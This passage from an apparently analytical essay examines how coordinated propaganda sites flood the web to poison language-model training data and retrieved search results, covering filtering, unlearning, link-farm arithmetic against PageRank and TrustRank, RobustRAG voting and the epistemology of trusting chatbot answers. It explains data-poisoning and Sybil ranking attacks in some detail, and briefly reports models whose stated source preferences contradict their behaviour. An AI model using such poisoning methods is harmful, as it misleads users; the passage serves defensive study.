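When ownership is unknown, a program can estimate a site's credibility. *CrediBench* (2025) does this using the text on sites, the links between them, and how both change over time. It classified sites with 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for an earlier method. But the labeled sites included malware and phishing as well as misinformation, so the 85% figure doesn't measure accuracy on propaganda alone.

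Judging whole sites seems practical. Ostendorff found that roughly half of the variation in quality scores lies between sites, and that three sampled pages give a useful estimate of the scores for the rest of a site. He proposes that crawlers sample a few pages from each site and collect more from those that score well. In his simulations, this found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per download as crawling every site to the same depth. If the scores measure style, though, the crawler would also collect more from a fluent propaganda site.

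Developers have had little incentive to use links to filter pages. Ostendorff notes that when the DCLM team sorted pages by PageRank, a measure based on links, no group of pages produced a better model than a random sample. A filter against flooding may still be worth paying for even if it doesn't improve benchmark scores.

Developers who weight text by its source also need to identify that source before they remove near-duplicates. When the Olmo 3 team found several near-copies, it kept the most recently crawled one, which may come from a republisher instead of the newspaper that wrote the article. A developer who assigned weights only after that step could give the article the republisher's weight.

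Graf and colleagues also propose comparing snapshots of a page over time and treating newly added comments as riskier. If a comment appears in one snapshot but not the next, a moderator may have deleted it. Developers could similarly wait to use new text until site owners have had time to remove spam, though this would make the model less current. But Common Crawl does not collect every page every month, so many pages have no recent snapshot to compare. Sudden growth in a site's output is also an ambiguous sign of flooding, since a real news event can cause it too.

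DFRLab recommends auditing public archives for known networks. This is the easiest proposal to carry out, because one group can publish a list that every developer can use. But a list of domains isn't enough, because most of the documents that matched Chinese state text in CulturaX were not on known government or news sites. An audit could also search for the text of known Pravda articles, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state media, although this would also flag pages that quote the articles to debunk them.

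### What developers disclose

The Olmo 3 team describes no step for checking whether web pages come from coordinated publishers. Ball and Hackemann cite Meta's 2024 account of Llama 3 for established practices such as removing duplicates, personal information, and unsafe or adult sites. Neither account shows what other large companies do privately.

Tilde says it describes its data sources and filters in detail to follow the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can study a published pipeline, but disclosure also lets outsiders search the corpus for known propaganda and report what the filters missed.

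### Removing what a model has learned

If a developer discovers planted text only after training, the surest remedy is to remove it from the corpus and train again. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the larger Olmo 3 model would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Large companies can afford that, but their models may cost far more to train. By comparison, running the rule-based filters on all 252.6 billion documents cost about $11,300.

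Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain documents. *Position* (2026), a paper on the term "machine unlearning", cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which all the documents to be forgotten were planted. Existing methods often failed to remove the planted behavior, across several kinds of attack and model. A developer facing a real flood would also have to find the planted documents.

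*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports better results for models that summarize text, and calls repair after training practical and effective. Summarizing is a narrower task than answering questions about the world, so the result may not apply to a false belief a model learned from thousands of articles. Post-training can still teach a chatbot to reject a particular falsehood, but Ball and Hackemann point out that such changes are shallower than those from pretraining and that further training can undo them.

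### Small developers and less-used languages

Small developers depend more on other people's filtering. Tilde combined existing collections instead of crawling the web itself, and its English text was too large for it to deduplicate again. DFRLab expects such developers to be more exposed because they rely on public archives and are less likely to check them rigorously.

Some languages also lack ready-made filters. *MoganBert-TR* found no quality classifier for Turkish, so it had a language model score about 6,000 documents and used the results to train its own. The final version agreed with the classifier it was trained to imitate on 94.4% of documents, which shows only that it copied that classifier's judgments. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) instead extends English classifiers to other languages, which saves work but carries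 over their standard of quality. Without such adaptation, the scores can be erratic. In Ostendorff's data, DCLM's classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while another English-trained classifier scored English sites higher.

The same number of planted pages is also a larger share of a smaller language. Suppose that 10,000 planted articles of 500 tokens each survive filtering in one of TildeOpen's languages:

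| Language | Tokens in the corpus | Planted share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 397.4 billion | 0.001% |
| Russian | 77.5 billion | 0.006% |
| Latvian | 9.8 billion | 0.05% |
| Irish | 0.3 billion | 1.7% |

Tilde repeated its Latvian text 2.35 times so that the model would learn the language better. The repetition would also have applied to any planted articles in that text.

Text in a small language is easier to inspect by hand, though. Tilde's staff examined the 300 most common domains in each language and found unsafe material and poor machine translations. Three hundred domains probably cover much more of the Latvian web than of the English one, and staff at a Latvian company are likely to recognize a fake Latvian newspaper.

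## Ranking and trusting sources at the moment of the answer

A chatbot can still find a fake newspaper through web search after a developer has removed it from the training corpus. But the search system picks perhaps ten pages for the model to evaluate, so both the search system and the model can run checks that would be much too slow for billions of documents.

### Matching and ranking

A search system usually starts by quickly comparing the question with every page in its index. One common method gives a page points for each word it shares with the question, and more points for rarer words. If someone asks whether the Mill Lane bridge is safe, "Mill" counts for much more than "the". A slower program then compares the best candidates with the question more carefully and ranks them. In one setup from *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, word matching reduced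 21 million Wikipedia passages to 1,000, and a neural network picked the final ten.

Neither step accounts for who wrote a passage, and a flooder can write pages that fit the question perfectly. Web search engines therefore also use signs of authority, such as links from other sites. Chatbots mostly get these signals from the search company they use. FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that Claude uses Brave's search engine and Gemini uses Google's index, while OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google but discloses less about it. Flooded pages that one search company has demoted may still rank well in a chatbot that uses another.

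### PageRank and link farms

PageRank, the method that made Google's name, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. The score of page $p$ is

$r(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$

where the sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, $\omega(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$, and $N$ is the number of pages on the web. The constant $\alpha$ is usually about 0.85. Each page thus divides 85% of its score among the pages it links to, and every page also receives the same small starting amount, $(1-\alpha)/N$, which can be called $s$.

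A link farm exploits that starting amount. Suppose that nobody links to a flooder's article about the bridge, so its score is $s$. The flooder then creates 100 pages that each contain a single link, to the article. Each has a score of $s$ and passes on $0.85s$, so the article's score becomes

$s + 100 \times 0.85s = 86s$

If the article links back to all 100 pages, some of its score returns to it and the total rises to about $310s$. By comparison, suppose an honest article has one link from a newspaper page that has a score of $1{,}000s$ and contains 20 links. The honest article scores only

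$s + \frac{0.85 \times 1{,}000s}{20} = 43.5s$

The flooder can also double the number of pages in the farm whenever he likes. This is a Sybil attack on the ranking, because PageRank gives each new page a little authority of its own.

Crude spam farms are easy to spot. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes one in which thousands of host names, each made from the name of a camera accessory, led to the same internet address. Search companies employed people to find such farms, but the work was slow and expensive.

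### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed giving the starting amount only to sites that a person has checked. In TrustRank, the score of page $p$ is

$t(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{t(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-\alpha)\,d(p)$

where $d(p)$ is an equal share for each approved seed site and zero for everything else. The 100 pages in the farm now start with nothing and pass on nothing. A million pages would do no better.

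TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. This becomes less reliable with distance from a good seed page, so trust shrinks at every link. In the paper's seven-page example, every page within two links of a good seed is good, but one of the three pages within three links is spam. The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista and checked over 2,000 by hand. They found that fewer than 200 seed sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web.

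A flooder now needs a link from a site that already has some trust. Suppose he gets one, and it brings his article an amount $x$. He can still gain a little by adding a helper page. If the article links only to the helper and the helper links only to the article, trust circulates between them and the article's score becomes

$\frac{x}{1-0.85^2} \approx 3.6x$

A thousand helpers would give him exactly the same $3.6x$, because they have no trust of their own to add.

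### Which reputation rules resist Sybils

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation rule is sybilproof. A rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of links, regardless of which site occupies which place in it. It is sybilproof if a participant can't gain standing by inventing other participants.

This is because a flooder could, in principle, copy the entire web, including every newspaper and every link between them. The copy would have the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric rule would have to give the fake newspapers the same scores as the real ones. The attack doesn't need to be this large. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric rule remains vulnerable to an attacker who may add only one participant. The theorem applies to PageRank because PageRank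 is symmetric.

Asymmetric rules start from a participant the user already trusts. One of them, max-flow, treats links as pipes of limited capacity and scores a site by how much could flow to it from that starting point. Anything that reaches the flooder's sites must come through links from honest sites. If those links can carry 3 units in total, none of his sites can score more than 3, however many he creates. If a rival's trust flows through his sites, he might still overtake that rival by cutting it off. Loiseau lists another rule, PathRank, that prevents this too.

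Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that even though max-flow is sybilproof, in that no false identity can outrank its owner, all the false identities together can gain a great deal. In the example above, fifty sites could each score 3, for a total of 150. If a chatbot reads the top five results and a score of 3 is enough to make the top five, one owner could fill the whole list. A search system can prevent this by calculating the flow to all the sites at once, so that the fifty have to share the 3 units.

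A system therefore resists Sybils by anchoring trust in something an attacker can't multiply. Douceur's trusted authority was one such anchor, and a list of seed sites is another. The attacker then has to get onto the list or get links from sites near it.

### Borrowed trust

Links from trusted sites are sometimes easy to get. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers who posted links on unmoderated message boards, and others who built "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as copies of software manuals, so that legitimate sites link to them. Hidden links on those pages then pass the trust on to spam. A fake local newspaper that publishes accurate weather and sports alongside an occasional planted story could attract links in much the same way.

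Buying an expired domain takes no such effort. When the AutoBait operators bought lapsed domains, other sites' links to the previous owners still pointed there, so TrustRank would have kept passing trust to the new owners. A search company could reduce this by ignoring older links when a domain lapses and changes hands. That would also hurt honest buyers, but they have no obvious claim to a reputation that somebody else earned.

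Press-release services and publishing platforms lend trust for a different reason. Search systems often score a whole site instead of each author on it, as Gyöngyi and colleagues did in their experiments. A company's announcement on a newspaper's website then benefits from the newspaper's score, and paid articles on Baijiahao benefit from Baidu's. To prevent this, the search system would have to score a site's sections separately and treat a press release as the work of the company that issued it.

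A site can borrow trust through its name as well as through links. A newspaper-style name such as the *Herald* may be enough to influence a model that reads the site.

### What models find convincing

In early tests, the features that make a text credible to people had little effect on language models' answers. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a sentence that said the passage was about the question substantially increased the chance that the model's answer agreed with it. Adding scientific references made little difference or even lowered that chance.

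This need not contradict Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that citing sources increased a page's share of an AI answer. The two studies measured different things, since a model can quote one page at length and still adopt another's conclusion. Wan and colleagues also left out the passages' web addresses, so they tested how models respond to a page's text, not to its publisher's reputation. The models were early ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-4.

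When Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models with named sources, the models favored institutions over individuals, newspapers with larger circulations, and social media accounts with more followers. Every source was fictional. The researchers made up newspaper names by combining invented places with common American titles, so the models could not have known anything about the papers' records. They responded to newspaper-like names and circulation figures, both of which any flooder can make up.

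Repetition still outweighed this preference. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect in one small model by showing it two conflicting tables, one of them repeated, and training it to answer as it had without the repetition. After this training, and with an added instruction to consider the sources, a repeated social media post shifted the model's preference by 7.2 points instead of 33.2. The training used identical copies, so it may not help with paraphrases.

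A cautious model could decline to answer when its sources conflict and it has no good reason to prefer one. But when the researchers added an option to say that the question couldn't be answered, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%, even when neither table had a source. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) similarly found that conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but not by a statistically significant amount.

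Asking a model which sources it prefers isn't a reliable way to find out. Schuster and colleagues compared each model's stated preferences with its behavior in 195 cases, and in 38 of them the behavior showed the opposite preference.

Current chatbots seem to be more selective about the sources they use. In an audit of questions in data voids, the Global Disinformation Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 read more Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites than Mistral Large did, but drew its answers from fewer state-linked sites. The two chatbots also differed in how they searched and how many sources they read, so the comparison doesn't isolate how each one judges a source. But it does show that a chatbot won't necessarily use a page that appears in its search results.

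### Answering separately, then voting

If a model reads ten pages together, a single planted page can influence how it interprets the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a defense called RobustRAG that keeps the pages apart:

1. The model answers the question from each page separately, or says that it doesn't know.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
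3. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again.

If nine pages name Everest as the highest mountain and a planted one names Fuji, "Fuji" appears in only one page's answer and is discarded. Repeating the word on the planted page doesn't help, because a keyword counts only once per answer.

The protection is easiest to calculate for a simple vote on a question with fixed options. Suppose the honest pages give the leading answer $a$ votes and the next most popular answer $b$ votes. Then $k$ planted pages can't change the winner as long as

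$a - b > k$

The table shows the votes for the true answer and the planted one among ten pages. In the middle column every honest page gives the true answer, and in the last column four of the honest pages contain nothing useful.

| Planted pages | All honest pages answer | Four honest pages don't answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 8 to 2 | 4 to 2 |
| 3 | 7 to 3 | 3 to 3 |
| 5 | 5 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
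| 6 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 6 |

In both cases, one or two planted pages are too few to change the answer, but six are enough. A flooder may need fewer if some honest pages are already wrong. For example, if five honest pages give the true answer and three repeat an outdated one, two planted pages that support the outdated answer produce a tie.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG mostly with one planted passage in ten. Attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time without RobustRAG succeeded about 10% of the time with it. On questions about recent news, the system answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked it. For 38% of these questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted passage contained. Such a proof is stronger than a good test result because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The models tested were older, but the arithmetic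 of the vote doesn't depend on the model.

The researchers acknowledge that the defense works only if useful honest passages outnumber planted ones, and that otherwise even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone. They consider a small number of planted pages realistic because an attacker is unlikely to capture all of a search engine's top results. That is reasonable for a well-covered subject, but in a data void the planted pages may be most of what exists. Later work makes the same assumption. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a similar defense, by default plants only one text among the eight retrieved (20%, rounded down).

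Voting may even do harm when most of the pages are planted. Lee and Kim's model received six planted paraphrases and only two passages with the correct answer, yet it gave the planted answer less than a quarter of the time. If it had answered from each passage separately and repeated that passage's claim, the planted answer would have won every vote by six to two. A model that receives all the passages together can detect that they conflict and decline to answer.

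The vote also counts pages, when it should count independent sources. RobustRAG can group several pages to produce a single answer, but it groups pages that are next to each other in the search results. If domain registrations showed that the six planted passages had one owner, the system could group pages by owner instead, and the true answer would win by two votes to one.

### Excluding known sites

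A simpler defense is to keep known propaganda sites out of the search results. The Global Disinformation Index tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites to exclude, comparing 34 answers given with the list to 34 matched answers given without it. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers given without the list and for one of the 34 given with it.

The list therefore worked as intended, but it did not detectably change how often Claude agreed with the false or contested claims. Claude agreed in 10 of the 34 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. The difference is about 9 percentage points, and if the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 22 points either way. The test was therefore too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

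Removing listed sites may have only a small effect, because propaganda claims spread to sites that are on no list. Claude may have found the claims there, as some chatbots did in 2025 after they stopped citing Pravda sites. Removing the flooder's own sites should help much more when an invented story exists only on them.

NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that the leading chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, while a model using NewsGuard's ratings of news sites and its list of debunked claims never did. NewsGuard sells both the ratings and the list. The test is much easier if the list includes the claims being tested, and the list can't help with a false story that hasn't been debunked yet.

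Some existing lists go unused. For example, EU sanctions on the Foundation to Battle Injustice did not keep its material out of the answers that Nilsson-Julien describes. This is partly because a sanctions list names organizations and a search filter needs web addresses, so somebody has to connect the foundation's many links to the name on the list.

The flooder can also start again under a new name. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, call this whitewashing and treat it as one of three main threats to reputation systems, along with Sybil attacks and careless or dishonest feedback. An exclusion list accepts any site it doesn't mention, so a blocked flooder only has to register another domain. TrustRank isn't vulnerable in this way because a new site starts with no trust, but honest new sites start with none too.

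### The cost to small honest sites

Suppose a resident notices a crack in the Mill Lane bridge and posts photographs on a new blog. The council says the bridge is safe, and fifty established newspapers repeat the statement. The blog is the only page with an original observation, but TrustRank gives it the same score as a page in a link farm. A ranking based on authority would fill the chatbot's results with fifty versions of the council's statement, which all trace back to one source.

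A stricter trust requirement removes honest pages along with planted ones. In an invented example, a data void has 20 planted pages and five honest ones, all on little-known sites. If the requirement removes 18 of the planted pages and three of the honest ones, the planted share falls from 80% to 50%. This is an improvement, but the chatbot loses most of the honest reporting and still can't distinguish the remaining honest pages from the planted ones. The actual balance would depend on how many of the honest sites have links from trusted ones.

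Large sites aren't necessarily reliable either. TrustRank was designed to separate reputable sites from spam, not to check whether their claims are true. Russia's main state outlets are long established and have many genuine links, including from newspapers that quote them. Favoring established sites would not have prevented most of the hostile-state citations in the Latvian election study, and might have made them more common.

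The best established sources may also be unavailable to a chatbot. According to FDD, paywalls and blocked crawlers keep chatbots from reading many major newspapers but not free state media, as with training data. A chatbot that favors large sites but can open only the free ones will favor state media more than its designers intended. Licensing agreements with publishers would help, though large publishers are more likely to get them than local papers.

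Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they note that special interests can capture institutions and that members of marginalized groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. The case for favoring authority is strongest for questions that an institution can check, such as the results of an election, and much weaker for questions about the institution's own conduct, such as whether a council has neglected its bridge.

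### Who should choose the trusted sources

Every rule that resists Sybils (many fake identities run by one actor) has to start from somebody's choice of whom to trust, and each group that could make that choice has a drawback. AI companies can act fastest, but they seldom publish their criteria. Rating organizations have expertise, but some make money from the lists they recommend. The encyclopedia article *Global Disinformation Index* says the organization gets part of its funding from technology companies that license its exclusion list and has been accused of political bias. Governments can give reasons for a sanction and let a court review it, but some would put their critics on the list.

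Cheng and Friedman's theorem requires an anchor, but not the same one for everyone. Users could choose their own seed sites or pick from lists that different organizations maintain. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol with guarantees that hold for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible preferences. But the protocol is for people who deal with one another repeatedly, and someone who asks a chatbot about a distant village may never learn whether the answer was right. Personal lists also wouldn't protect users who include RT among their seed sites.

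People would agree more easily on who owns a site than on whether to trust it. A shared public register of ownership would let a search system limit each owner to one or two of the ten places, whatever the owner's politics. A site's owner could challenge a mistaken entry with documents, which is much harder to do with a poor reliability rating. The register would miss owners who hide well, and it would not remove an openly state-owned site from the results. But it would help stop fifty sites with one known owner from taking all ten places, and it would not reduce the chance of the blog about the bridge appearing.

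## Whether a flooded web undermines belief in AI answers

Without such a register, somebody who asks a chatbot about the Mill Lane bridge can't easily find out whether one owner is behind all the pages it used. A skeptic could argue that the user therefore has no good reason to believe the answer:

1. An answer deserves belief only if it tracks independent evidence, so that different evidence would have led to a different answer.
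2. A flood can change the answer without changing the evidence.
3. The user can't tell a flooded answer from a sound one.
4. So the user is not justified in believing the answer.

The argument applies to every chatbot answer, so if it were sound, people shouldn't believe a chatbot even about the capital of France. That is a reason to suspect the argument contains a mistake.

### How common floods would have to be

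The second premise is true of some questions, as the demonstration with the nonexistent wristband showed. But the premise is only about what a flood can do, and the conclusion depends on how often floods do it. Suppose that a chatbot is right 95% of the time when nobody has flooded the question and 20% of the time when somebody has. If floods have reached a share $q$ of the questions on some subject, a user who can't tell which ones should have a confidence of

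$0.95(1-q) + 0.20q$

This is 94.8% if floods have reached one question in 300, 87.5% if they have reached one in ten, and 57.5% if they have reached half. The user can therefore be justified even if the third premise is true, as long as floods on the subject are rare.

The user can make a rough estimate of $q$ even if, as the skeptic may reply, she doesn't know it exactly. For example, an army may gain much more by lying about a village than anyone would by lying about the boiling point of water. Even if she can tell only that $q$ is below one in ten, her confidence should still be at least 87.5%. The language she uses may also matter, since the Latvian election study found hostile-state sources far more often in Russian answers than in Latvian ones.

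### Whether trust has to be earned

The first premise requires more than some philosophers think a listener needs. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the view of Tyler Burge and Richard Foley that a person may believe what someone tells her unless she has a reason not to, even if she knows nothing about the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this view non-reductionism. Reductionists hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. They object that trusting speakers by default would let us believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The sites used to flood the web are much like that blogger's.

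If trust is the default, knowing that floods exist is little reason to suspend it, but learning that a campaign has published fifty pages about this particular bridge is a good one. Goldman gives a similar case. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You may believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Merely hearing that a few people somewhere describe traffic blindfolded would hardly affect your trust in him.

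If trust has to be earned, a chatbot's general record isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to treating testimony as a single category: your friends may be very reliable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. A year of good recipes from a chatbot is little evidence that it will be right about whether a village has been captured. Checking can also be circular, as when Bill vouches for Alice, Carly for Bill, and Alice for Carly. Checking one chatbot against another that uses the same search index has a similar problem.

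Goldman suggests that children may get good evidence early on for trusting people. A child sees the cat that her mother is talking about, and sees that her mother sees it too. A chatbot hasn't seen the cat, so this evidence doesn't carry over to it. A user can build up a record of the chatbot's accuracy by asking about things she can check herself, such as a local shop's opening hours, but she can't do this for events on a distant front line.

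Some philosophers combine the two views, holding that the listener needs only enough reason to make trust not irrational, but that the speaker must also be reliable. This combined view seems to fit AI answers best, because it explains how flooding the web can leave a careful user without justification even though she has made no mistake.

### When an answer reports "many sources"

Suppose the chatbot answers that many sources report the bridge is unsafe. Goldman doubts that such numbers mean much if the sources are like a guru's followers, who believe whatever he believes. Let $H$ be the claim that the bridge is unsafe, and let $X$ and $Y$ be two sites' reports of it. Together, the reports multiply the odds of $H$ by

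$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$

The first fraction is the effect of the first report alone. If the second site copies everything on the first, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the second report changes nothing. It also changes nothing if the site copies only 80% of the articles, provided the site is no more likely to copy true ones than false ones. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

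A second report of a claim adds evidence if its publisher is more likely to repeat the claim when it is true. If an editor reprints 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones, seeing a story reprinted doubles the odds that it is true, which would raise a reader's confidence from 70% to 82%. The editor only has to notice sometimes that a story is wrong, which he can do without checking the facts in person.

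The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who depend on someone else's belief can still add support to it. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked the answer first, or at least made sure Beth was good at logic, his agreement gives an onlooker more reason to believe it. If he merely parroted her, Lackey accepts that his agreement adds no support, but she attributes this to his irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth.

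The disagreement with Goldman is smaller than it looks, since a Chad who checks is like the editor, and his agreement counts under Goldman's formula too. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, also denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. But the sites in a flood would publish the claim whatever the facts were, so their repetition adds no support on anyone's account. Lackey's point applies to honest outlets that pick up a planted story. A newspaper that usually rejects false stories adds support to any story it prints, even a false one, so its mistakes are especially useful to a flooder.

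Barnett argues that dependence itself is what matters, using an example about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn judges by a chicken's head movements, and millions of people judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions' judgments amount to one application of one method. For the same reason, the fifty newspapers that repeat the council's statement about the bridge don't outweigh the resident's blog just because there are more of them.

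Barnett's test is whether one could have predicted the second opinion from the first. A user can apply this test to the pages a chatbot cites. If she could have guessed everything on the second page after reading the first, the second has probably added little.

### What agreement between witnesses can prove

Agreement can be very strong evidence when the sources are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis on unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. False witnesses could have told many different stories, so several of them are unlikely to have told the same one by chance.

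Olsson (2002) argues in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that agreement among witnesses makes a claim more probable only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and each report makes the claim somewhat more probable by itself. Agreement among fully independent witnesses is worthless if each report is worthless alone. Olsson also quotes Lewis's remark that otherwise liars could serve the truth by getting together and making their stories agree.

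In *Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2004), a formula gives the right level of confidence after $n$ equally reliable, independent witnesses make the same report:

$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)x^n}$

Here $a$ is the initial probability of the claim, and $x$ is the chance that a witness makes the report if the claim is false, divided by the chance if the claim is true. The table is for a claim with an initial probability of 1% and witnesses who are twice as likely to make the report if the claim is true.

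| Number of reports | From independent witnesses | From one witness and sites that copy the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 24% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 2.0% |

The phrase "many sources report" fits either column, so it could justify almost any level of confidence.

Odd details make the danger worse. *Testimony* (2003) discusses reports that are "too odd not to be true", where several independent witnesses may be more convincing when they agree on something unlikely. If four strangers all name a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen, they are unlikely to have invented the same name separately, but one person with four websites can invent it and repeat it on each site.

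In some cases, a second positive result from the same instrument supports a hypothesis more than one from a different instrument, which seems at first to help the flooder. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or gives random results. Suppose that the hypothesis starts at 50%, that the instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time. One positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 69%. A second positive result raises it to 84% if it comes from another instrument, but to 88% if it comes from the same one. A random instrument would probably have contradicted its first positive result, so a second one is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

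This doesn't apply to a flood, because a propagandist doesn't answer at random. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) replaces the random errors with a systematic bias, and separate sources are then better than a single shared one. In the example, a biased instrument that always repeats itself would leave the probability at 69% however many results it gave. Claveau compares this to running the same calculation twice on the same data. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* adds that a long run of consistent results should sometimes make us suspicious, because even a good instrument makes random errors. A user might become wary if twenty articles about a battle agree on every detail.

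### A true answer among flooded ones

Suppose an army claims to have captured 20 villages, and a campaign has published dozens of pages about each. But the army has captured only one, where two reporters watched the troops arrive. A user who knows nothing about the campaign happens to ask a chatbot about that village. The chatbot finds the reporters' articles and correctly answers that the army has captured it.

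A well-known example in epistemology has the same structure. A driver passes through a county full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the only real barn. She correctly believes it is a barn. Many philosophers deny that she knows it, because she would have believed the same of any of the fakes. Others reply that she is looking at a real barn in good light, and that the fakes down the road are irrelevant to whether she knows.

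The user's answer meets the skeptic's first premise, since it rests on what two people saw. Her belief seems reasonable, given what she knows. Whether it counts as knowledge depends on how one judges the driver. The example therefore suggests that a flood can threaten knowledge on neighboring questions without making belief unreasonable, even where it has changed nothing.

This changes once she learns about the campaign. If the chatbot would have given the same answer about all 20 villages, and she knows that the army captured only one of them, her confidence should drop to 5% until she looks at the evidence. An answer that the army had *not* captured a village would be less suspect, because this campaign never publishes such denials.

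Fake barns in one county don't lead anyone to conclude that drivers in other counties can't recognize a barn. Likewise, the skeptic has to explain why false claims about 19 villages should cast doubt on an AI answer about French grammar. It is harder to say whether they cast doubt on answers about another war. For those answers, the user has to judge how similar the motives and available sources are.

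### Who is speaking

People spread falsehoods too. Goldman makes the same point about rumors as he does about the guru's followers. Hearing a rumor from a fourth person gives no further reason to believe it if all four simply believed what they heard. If the skeptic's argument ruled out believing chatbots, it would also rule out believing most news and conversation.

But people who hear a rumor usually know who told them, and can ask how that person found out. When a chatbot repeats planted text, it is less clear who is speaking. The flooder wrote the claim but never addressed the user, the developer may never have seen the claim, and the model produced the sentence without having observed the bridge.

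Goldman mentions Burge's idea that a speaker passes on her own justification to the listener. If an engineer inspects a bridge and finds a defect, a newspaper reports her findings and a chatbot summarizes the report, the user may inherit the engineer's justification. If a flooder invented the defect, there is no justification to pass on. The chatbot's sentence may be the same in both cases, so the user needs to know where the claim came from. Here it is best to treat the original source as the speaker and the chatbot as a messenger.

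If a chatbot evaluates sources and usually warns about doubtful claims, the lack of a warning is some evidence that a claim is true. The Global Disinformation Index's audit suggests that this evidence is weak in data voids, since both models it tested presented some false or contested claims as true.

When an AI answer doesn't show its sources, the user loses some of the best evidence for judging it. Goldman lists evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts, including their arguments, how many others agree with them, their credentials, and their interests. An answer without sources can still contain arguments and claim wide agreement, both of which a flooder can manufacture. But the user can't see that the claim came from a defense ministry with an interest in it. Goldman also cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well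 for a convincing one. A chatbot may use the same calm, fluent prose for an eyewitness report and a planted story.

### How much to check

One could argue that a user should defer to a chatbot that is right more often than she is. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) discusses a version of this argument that Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski apply to human authorities. Suppose a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats learn to pick green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green only 75% of the time, so they are right just 62.5% of the time. Similarly, someone who mixes her own judgment with a better source's can be right less often than if she always deferred.

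Lackey objects that someone who defers completely has no way to reject even an outrageous claim, because the authority's word replaces all her other evidence. Flooding adds another difficulty, because the argument for deferring relies on the chatbot's average record, and a flooder picks the questions on which that record is misleading. Lackey proposes treating experts as advisors instead of authorities, which suits chatbots too. A resident who drives over the bridge every day should be able to weigh what she has seen against the chatbot's answer.

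Visible citations weaken the third premise, since a user who can't tell a flooded answer from a sound one at a glance may be able to after ten minutes' work. But checking fails if the cited pages share one root, and Bara's theorem shows that their text alone can't always reveal this. A check is worth its cost $c$ if

$p \times d \times L > c$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, and $L$ is the loss it would prevent. Suppose that a bad bicycle would waste $500, the recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong, and ten minutes of checking is worth $5 to the buyer. A check that catches half of all mistakes is worth $25. Opening five more reviews from the same campaign might catch 2% of them, which makes it worth only $1.

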